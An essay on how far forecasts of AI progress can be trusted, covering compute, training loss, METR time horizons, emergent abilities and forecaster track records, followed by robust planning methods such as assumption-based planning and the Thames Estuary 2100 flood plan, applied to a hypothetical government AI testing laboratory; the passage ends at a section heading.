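Rocket engineers could see the intercontinental missile coming for years, but nobody had any warning of the first ceramic superconductor. Planners face both kinds of change in AI. The leading models have used steadily more computing power for over a decade, and a planner can reasonably expect next year's models to use more again. It is much harder to predict whether one of them will prove a particular theorem or alarm a particular parliament.

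A planner can decide how far to trust a forecast by taking each quantity through four steps:

1. Look for a record. Somebody must have measured the quantity in the same way for several years, or there is no trend to extend.
2. Ask what the number averages over. An average over thousands of tasks or billions of words hardly moves when one of them changes suddenly. A yes-or-no result on a single task has no such protection.
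3. Test the trend on the past. Hide the last year or two of data, extend the earlier line and see how far it misses. A plan should allow for at least that much error.
4. Ask whether the outcome depends on how people respond to the change. If it does, a technical trend cannot settle it.

Computing power, training loss and average scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are smooth aggregates. They usually pass the first two steps and don't depend much on public opinion, and the third step shows how much error to expect in forecasts of them. Success at a particular task, such as breaking into a bank's network, is a specific ability. Public alarm, new laws and consumer demand are social reactions.

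### Smooth trends that change slope

Computing power is the easiest to forecast, because companies order chips and build data centers long before they use them to train models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with computing power C roughly as

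L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks an aggregate measure closer to practical work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI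 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 10. Someone who extended the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have expected a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had since added harder tasks, but extending a trend based on six years of data gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about four within 20 months.

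Close observers did notice the trend speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had also thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, because companies were spending heavily on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, but that did not happen. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), written after METR's early-2026 update, forecast that the fast pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning was a sizable share of computing costs. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

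Training loss changed slope more sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's internal record of the loss for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

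An explanation followed within days. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. On this account, the break was OpenAI catching up. This may well be right, and somebody who knew in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled could have expected a recovery at some point, but could not have used that to forecast the month or the steepness.

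The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the break might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Two indices that combine many capability tests show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on December 5 METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem.

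Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports scores of 127 and 149 for them on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be immediately after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out the later stage. A ministry that tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress from 2023 to late 2025.

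### How much the numbers mean

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

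Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so an apparent doubling of progress may come from how the test is scored.

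Results on test tasks also carry over poorly to ordinary work, which is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap had been widening since June. A planner forecasting when AI will do a department's work should extrapolate from departmental records where they exist.

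Companies hold better records than outsiders. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so governments cannot redo the calculation.

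### Why an ability can appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones did well, with little in between. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the success rate rises from 1 percent to 12, 36 and 82 percent. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden gains became gradual. More than 92 percent of the emergent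 abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

Their argument explains much about sudden jumps in AI ability but does less to make them predictable. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge danger, because a burglar who gets 19 of 20 steps right still doesn't get into the building. Partial credit also helps only a forecaster who has already identified the task and knows its steps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models performed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even under gradual scoring.

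Averaging also hides jumps. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a certain skill, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1 when it acquires the skill. The loss curve would still look smooth, because the average loss would fall by only 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the yearly improvement at OpenAI before 2026.

Some sudden jumps in ability have a gradual cause inside the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It soon memorised its training examples but failed on all others. Thousands of training rounds later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The researchers examined the network's internal workings and found that it had learned to add using trigonometry. They then measured how much it relied on this method at each point in training, and found that its reliance had grown steadily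 since long before the accuracy rose. This measure would have given good warning of the jump, but the researchers could define it only after they knew what the network had learned.

Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks, the copies split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the proportion that learned it rose gradually with model size. A company that trains only one very large model sees just one of the possible results, so the skill may seem to appear suddenly even if training many copies would have shown a gradual rise in the success rate.

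Forecasters have made some progress at short range. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra training on a chosen task brings out an ability in models that would otherwise be too small to have it. They used this to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the computing power. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for training compute, this gives a little under a year of warning, and only for an ability that somebody has thought to test. The record over longer periods is poor. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

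It is somewhat easier to say where sudden gains are likely. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. The models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful.

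### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a severe test of these forecasts because its famous problems are old, well defined and easy to ask about in a survey. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that carry a million dollars each. Their median estimate was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

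OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The researchers had forecast thirty years, but it took 23 months. Wilbur Wright had similarly forecast fifty years for human flight, which took two.

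Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 may still have given 2026 some probability. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, put the probability of the advance by December 2027 at 7 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Todd's score on this question was (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. One bad score proves little, because events that deserve a 7 percent probability sometimes happen, but almost everybody missed in the same direction. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

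The aggregate score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems whose answers the examiners know, had given a signal. The best score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to about 41 percent a year later and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd says he had not expected it to rise so quickly, and had thought the gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas might be wider. Even someone who had forecast the score perfectly would have needed to guess the size of that gap.

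Knowing how fast discoveries were coming also did not let anyone predict what they would be. The work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows as a power of their size. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the best known upper limit on that exponent, and many expected it to end at 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. A forecaster might have predicted many new theorems for 2026 but, as Popper's argument implies, could not have predicted which ones, or which beliefs they would overturn.

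### How forecasters scored

The largest public test began in 2022, when 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were experts in various fields and 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the results.

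Four questions were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent probability, and experts 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were.

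Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also not clearly related to people's views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a government can't use the results to decide whose long-range warnings to believe.

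Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, what several figures would be at the end of the year.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
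| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The respondents were not typical of the public, since they followed AI keenly and half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. But those who expected this before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The respondents were less sure what the gains would mean. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a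 model could give a novice meaningful help.

Todd's review covers the following 18 months and finds that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the best models passed it before the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Progress was faster than Todd's stated ranges in two of his five formal forecasts. He credits most forecasters with correctly expecting no large effect on employment or national income by now, a success that critics of AI would also claim.

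Todd blames part of his error on having to choose which trend to extend, a choice that everyone who forecasts from trends faces. AI progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, faced the same choice a year later. In January 2026 she forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by December, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. She then raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Her original forecast looks closer than the revised one to METR's November figure of up to 27 hours. The tasks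 had changed, so neither forecast can be scored cleanly, but forecasters can easily overcorrect after a surprise.

### How people respond

ChatGPT contained little new technology, and no jump in benchmark scores accounts for the public and political response to it. OpenAI had offered closely related models to software developers for months before it released one as a free chatbot in November 2022, calling it a research preview. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. That November, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

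In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor counts among his incongruent forecasts a world where machines could hold a conversation but the public had not noticed. People had prepared arguments for politicians who would not listen, and were unready when it became much easier to ask for laws.

He does not think the reaction was always foreseeable. Ten years earlier, many people expected AI to improve in leaps, so anything as capable as ChatGPT might not exist until shortly before AI transformed the world. He suggests that sometime between the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, gradual progress became plain enough for a careful person to list a public awakening among the possibilities. He also thinks the awakening partly refutes Yudkowsky's claim that no fire alarm would sound. Forecasters sometimes have to wait for events to show how a trend will unfold, but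 he says they can ask in advance which early signs would mean that their usual picture is wrong.

This is good advice for finding possibilities, but not for estimating how strong a response will be. After forecasters missed the public reaction of 2023, respondents to the 2025 survey expected concern to rise, but they overestimated the increase. The median forecast implied a rise of more than one and a half percentage points, and the actual rise was about a quarter of a point. Some had thought that job losses and safety fears would capture public attention that year. Respondents also underestimated by half how much people and firms would pay for AI, so no single adjustment would correct both errors.

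### The case for trusting the trend

A sceptic could reply that anyone extrapolating trends should have expected all of this. A trend formula did as well as the combined judgement of 169 people in the 2022 tournament. Many readers thought *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, was wildly fast, but Todd estimates that events have so far moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Trend followers also did well at predicting AI's own forecasting ability. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but a year later found them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

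The sceptic is right about many aggregates. Graphs of benchmark scores were public in 2024, so anyone who assumed that the scores would stall had less excuse than the Tunisian police had in 2010. However, some of the formula's success in the tournament came from questions about slow changes or rare events, where extending the present is hard to beat. Extending a trend in AI also required choosing which years to include and which quantity to measure. Todd and Cotra, who both study the trend seriously, drew different lines at different times and missed in both directions. The method could not be applied to an unsolved theorem, because there was no trend to extend.

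AI may improve on this record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It lists conditional questions among those still to be tested, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if they adopt a rule or delay a product.

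Until someone shows that such forecasts are reliable, a company or government can divide its assumptions as follows.

| Quantity | A plan may rest on | A plan may not rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Growth over the next year or two, checked against chip orders and construction | The same growth rate for many years |
| Training loss | A company's prediction for its next model, made from smaller ones | A constant yearly fall, or loss as a measure of what the finished model can do |
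| Average benchmark scores and time horizons | Further improvement, at a speed that could double or halve | A single doubling time, or the same performance in real work |
| Specific abilities | Small-scale tests of named abilities, for somewhat under a year ahead; faster gains where a computer can check the answer | A date of arrival, or expert opinion that an ability is decades away |
| Commercial demand | A wide range around the recent growth rate | The median forecast |
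| Public and political reaction | Some response to a change that people can see for themselves | Its timing, its strength or the laws that follow |

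## Choosing policies that do not depend on one forecast

A government that knows which forecasts to distrust still has to choose a policy. Planners usually pick the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and adopt the policy that does best in it. Walker (2015) warns in *Adapt or Perish* that such a policy can do much worse if the future differs even slightly from the one expected. He recommends that planners ask "which actions available today are likely to serve best in the future" rather than what will happen.

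Walker points out that planning for the worst case is expensive and may still fail, because the surprise that arrives may not be the one people prepared for. Researchers who study deep uncertainty mostly look instead for policies that either do acceptably in a wide range of futures or change as the future becomes clearer.

### Finding the assumptions that hold a plan up

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the United States Army and published it in 1993, when the army had just lost the Soviet opponent that most of its plans took for granted. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

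1. Write down what has to be true for the plan to work, including things that nobody mentions because they seem obvious.
2. Pick out the assumptions that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and would force a change of plan if they did.
3. For each of these, choose a warning sign that would show the assumption failing.
4. Look for actions that would make the assumption more likely to hold.
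5. Choose a hedge, which is something to do now that would limit the damage if the assumption failed anyway.

In Walker's own method, dynamic adaptive planning, the planner also sets a threshold for each warning sign, decides in advance what to do when it is reached, and does the design work and budgeting for that response early.

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes how Jan Kwakkel and colleagues applied this approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The basic plan was to make fuller use of the existing runways and start work on another. More noise was certain, so the plan included insulation or compensation for the neighbours from the start. The airline KLM might move its main hub to Paris, so the airport would hedge by attracting other airlines. If emissions from aircraft using Schiphol rose by more than 10 percent, the airport would charge polluting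 planes more to land.

### Running a policy through many futures

Robust decision making, another RAND method, uses computer simulations to find the conditions in which a policy fails. It belongs to a family of methods that begin with a decision and work back to the forecasts it needs. Helgeson illustrates the idea with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs by Casey Brown and colleagues. They counted the existing reservoirs as failing if the chance of fully meeting the city's demand for water in any year fell below 95 percent, then calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would cause that. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely those conditions were, rather than predict Boston's weather in detail.

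A ministry could treat AI the same way. It would ask how fast AI would have to improve for the ministry's inspectors to fall behind, which is easier to answer than how fast AI will improve.

Most policies depend on more than two unknowns. David Groves and Robert Lempert studied water supply in southern California with a model that had 16 uncertain inputs, such as population growth and the cost of saving water. They compared 24 strategies, starting with the one that looked best under the state's own forecast of demand, and simulated the years 2000 to 2030 under 500 combinations of the inputs. To judge the results they used regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy available there:

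regret = result of the best policy in that future − result of this policy in that future.

The state's preferred strategy failed in a simulated future if its regret, measured in cost, exceeded a set amount. A program searched the failures for simple conditions that most of them shared, and found two. In one, which Groves and Lempert called "Soft Landing", the strategy provided more water than people needed. In the other, "Rapid Growth", it provided too little. Describing both took only three of the 16 inputs.

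These descriptions were rough, since they covered only 75 percent of the failures, and the strategy did well enough in nearly 40 percent of the futures that fitted them. Groves and Lempert accepted this imprecision because officials can remember and discuss two scenarios defined by three numbers. Officials can then improve the strategy where it fails and run the simulations again. They need probabilities only at the end, and only for the few scenarios that affect the choice.

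### The Thames Estuary plan

The third method, adaptive pathways, is mainly about timing. Planners map which actions remain possible after each choice and work out when each action must begin. London's flood defences are the best-known example.

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides from the North Sea. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and several smaller barriers, it protects 1.42 million people. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, adopted a plan for the rest of the century without knowing how fast the sea would rise. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumed a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but could be adapted to as much as 2.7 metres.

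It can adapt because the agency fixed the height of each improvement and left the date open. A wall of a given height protects against the same water level whether the sea reaches it in 2050 or 2080. If the sea rises faster, the agency brings the work forward. The agency also has to allow for the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work:

latest date to decide = date when the present defence stops being enough − lead time.

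The agency expects that in 2070 the barrier will stop giving enough protection against storm tides. It now allows 30 years for design, approval and construction, so it must choose what comes next by 2040.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options. Four have similar balances of costs and benefits: improving the barrier, improving it later and storing flood water on marshes in the meantime, or building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. The other three have a second set of gates and locks for ships. They cost too much to justify now, but the agency expects to need one of them by 2120 whatever it chooses in 2040. It can add the gates and locks to a new barrier at either site, or convert the existing barrier. Until it decides, it needs rights to the land for every option, because land on the estuary is in demand and planning permission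 is slow.

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how many people live on the flood plain. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The agency revises the whole plan every ten years, and the first full revision was in 2023.

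| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The height of the upstream walls affects how long the barrier lasts, because higher walls let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year.

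The Environment Agency moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier but kept the same replacement date, because it had concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. In 2012 it had favoured two of the options for the barrier. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar, so it kept them all open. If it had bought land only for the two it favoured, it would have had fewer options to choose from.

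The plan may already need another revision. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes summarises a *Financial Times* report from August 2026 in which senior agency officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates had closed more often than expected and were wearing out faster. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, so the latest date for a decision falls between 2020 and 2030. The official deadlines have not changed, but The Greenwich Wire (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "actively assessing options", including replacement.

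Part of the trouble was that the agency predicted future closures from the height of ordinary spring tides and left out river flooding, which it had also measured. The barrier also closes when heavy rain swells the river, to keep the tide from adding to the flood. Carbon Brief reported that 38 of the 43 closures in the 2013/14 season, up to mid-February, were for river flooding. The *Financial Times* says the agency expects to reach 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the upstream walls are due to be raised. The agency can't simply raise the walls sooner, because it owns only 12 percent of the defences and must persuade the other owners.

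### Two assumptions in an AI policy

Suppose a government decides at the end of 2026 to build a public laboratory that will test every leading AI model before its release. The laboratory will be fully staffed in 2031, because ministers have been told to expect AI in about 2032 that could transform the world. The plan rests on many assumptions, such as that the laboratory can hire good testers. Researchers have challenged two of its other assumptions in print.

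Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues against planning for a single arrival date for advanced AI. Well-informed people disagree widely about when it will come, and most of them are individually unsure too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading advocate of early dates, gave 2028 as the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. But he put only a 27 percent chance on its coming by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10 percent chance that it would come more than 25 years later. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three to a hundred years away.

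A laboratory that opens in 2031 has about a one in five chance of being too late on Ord's figures, and more than a one in two chance on Kokotajlo's. Ord also warns that ministers who hear such ranges are likely to make the mistake of either choosing whichever date they like, since experts call it credible, or waiting for the uncertainty to clear, by which time it will probably be too late for anything but hasty measures.

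A late arrival causes different problems. Ord writes that by 2035 the leading companies, core technologies and governments may have changed, and people who warned of AI in the 2020s may have lost credibility. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may be doing too little work that takes more than five years to produce results, such as founding a research field.

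The laboratory's other doubtful assumption is that advanced AI will arrive in an otherwise normal world. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three routes to it. AI might change little until it suddenly began improving itself rapidly. It might first transform the economy, creating great fortunes and putting many people out of work while governments struggled to keep up. Or it might first change how people find information and make decisions, for better or worse. A rule written for one of these worlds may be useless in another. Lizka Vaintrob, a co-author, writes that if the assumption is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless.

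The assumption may be worth keeping because progress might be too fast for earlier systems to change much, and because people who prepare now might have the most influence in a world that everyone else had neglected. Vaintrob and her colleagues find these arguments unconvincing, partly because existing systems seem nearly able to cause large changes and partly because technologies rarely improve in large jumps. Their second reason is weaker than their first, since about one technology in ten does make such a jump and progress often stays fast afterwards.

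Applied to the laboratory, assumption-based planning gives something like this:

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | Warning sign | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will not arrive before 2031 | Companies use dangerous models before anyone outside has tested them | AI takes over much of the companies' own research | Start a small team now with borrowed experts |
| It will arrive soon after 2031 | Parliament cuts the budget and the tests go out of date | Years pass without the expected effects | Write the law around harms, without naming today's methods |
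| Companies will release their best models, as they do now | The strongest models stay inside the companies, and the laboratory never sees them | A widening gap between internal and public models | Take legal power to test models before internal use |
| Human testers can handle the work | Models arrive faster than people can examine them | A growing queue | Develop and check automated tests |

The last two rows break "a normal world" into checkable claims. The government could also try to make an assumption come true. Vaintrob and her colleagues suggest speeding up the development of AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, so that these arrive before more dangerous systems. A reader replied that an authoritarian government with early access to such tools could use them to secure its power permanently.

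### A policy that is best in no scenario

Another policy suggested by the hedges is to start a small testing team now and expand it in stages. A regret table can compare this with the original laboratory, an emergency programme and waiting. The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and combine the harm a policy prevents with its cost. Regret is in brackets.

| Policy | AI arrives before 2029 | 2029 to 2036 | 2037 or later | Largest regret |
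|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 80 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 (70) | 70 |
| Full laboratory in 2031 | 10 (70) | 80 (0) | 60 (30) | 70 |
| Wait | 0 (80) | 30 (50) | 90 (0) | 80 |
| Small team, expanded in stages | 60 (20) | 75 (5) | 75 (15) | 20 |

Each of the first three policies is the best in one column and bad in another. The small team is never the best, so a planner who considered only the most likely column would never pick it. But it is never more than 20 points behind the best policy, which makes it the choice that minimizes the largest regret.

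The small team also does best on average for people with different forecasts. Kokotajlo's figures give the three periods probabilities of 28, 48 and 24 percent, and Ord's give roughly 10, 40 and 50, though they are forecasting slightly different things. The small team averages 71 points on Kokotajlo's figures and 74 on Ord's, compared with 56 and 63 for the next best policy. The two men could therefore agree on the policy while still disagreeing about the date.

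The result depends on the scores. If the small team scored less than 10 before 2029, perhaps because companies refused to let it see their models, its largest regret would exceed 70 and it would lose its advantage. The ministry should therefore find out early whether companies will cooperate. Regret also depends on which policies are on the list, since adding a very good one raises the regret of all the others.

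### Objections

Scenarios leave out whatever their authors did not imagine, and running more of them doesn't solve this. Groves and Lempert's study held the climate fixed across all 500 of its Californian futures. Assumption-based planning is somewhat less exposed, because people can ask what they would do if an assumption failed without knowing why it might fail. A government can prepare for companies keeping their best models private, whether the reason is security, profit or something nobody has thought of. But people must still notice the assumption, and they may overlook the most dangerous ones because they are so familiar.

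Critics also say that these methods only postpone the need for probabilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and not others, so someone must judge which scenarios are more likely. Robust decision making also depends partly on experts' beliefs, because experts choose the range for each input at the start. The critics are right that these methods do not avoid forecasting, though the methods can make it easier. Using the scores above, the emergency programme beats the small team on average only if the chance of arrival before 2029 is at least 43 percent. Waiting is the best option only if the chance of arrival in 2037 or later is above 75 percent. Officials can often say whether they think a probability is above or below such a threshold, even if they could not defend an exact figure.

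A government that tries to prepare for every future may end up paying for everything. The Thames planners avoided this by choosing not to provide some protection. They will not build locks yet, and they will let the flood risk rise on some marshes in the outer estuary because they have few buildings. An AI ministry would likewise have to say which failures it will accept, and expect its cheap preparations to become more expensive. The estimated cost of the Thames work up to 2100 has risen by half since 2012, to £16.2 billion, and the officials who spoke to the *Financial Times* put the cost of a new barrier alone at £20 billion or more.

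The most serious objection to copying the Thames plan is that AI is much harder to monitor. Southend's sea-level record goes back to 1911, anyone can check it, and at the recent rate the sea rises 18 millimetres in the five years between reviews. At its latest doubling time, METR's time horizon for AI would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, though that pace may not last. Companies also hold much of the best evidence about their models. Even the Thames review ran late, with the agency publishing in April 2023 a revised plan it had promised for 2022. That delay matters little for the sea but would cover several generations of AI models.

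Reviews every five years would therefore be useless for AI, and even yearly ones might be too slow. Working out lead times is still worthwhile, because hiring testers or passing a law takes a certain amount of time however fast the models improve. A government that knows it needs two years to staff a laboratory also knows that a shorter warning would come too late, so it can start earlier or find ways to work faster. The Thames history suggests adding a margin, since both lead times the agency revised in 2023 had been too short.

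### How far AI policy uses these methods

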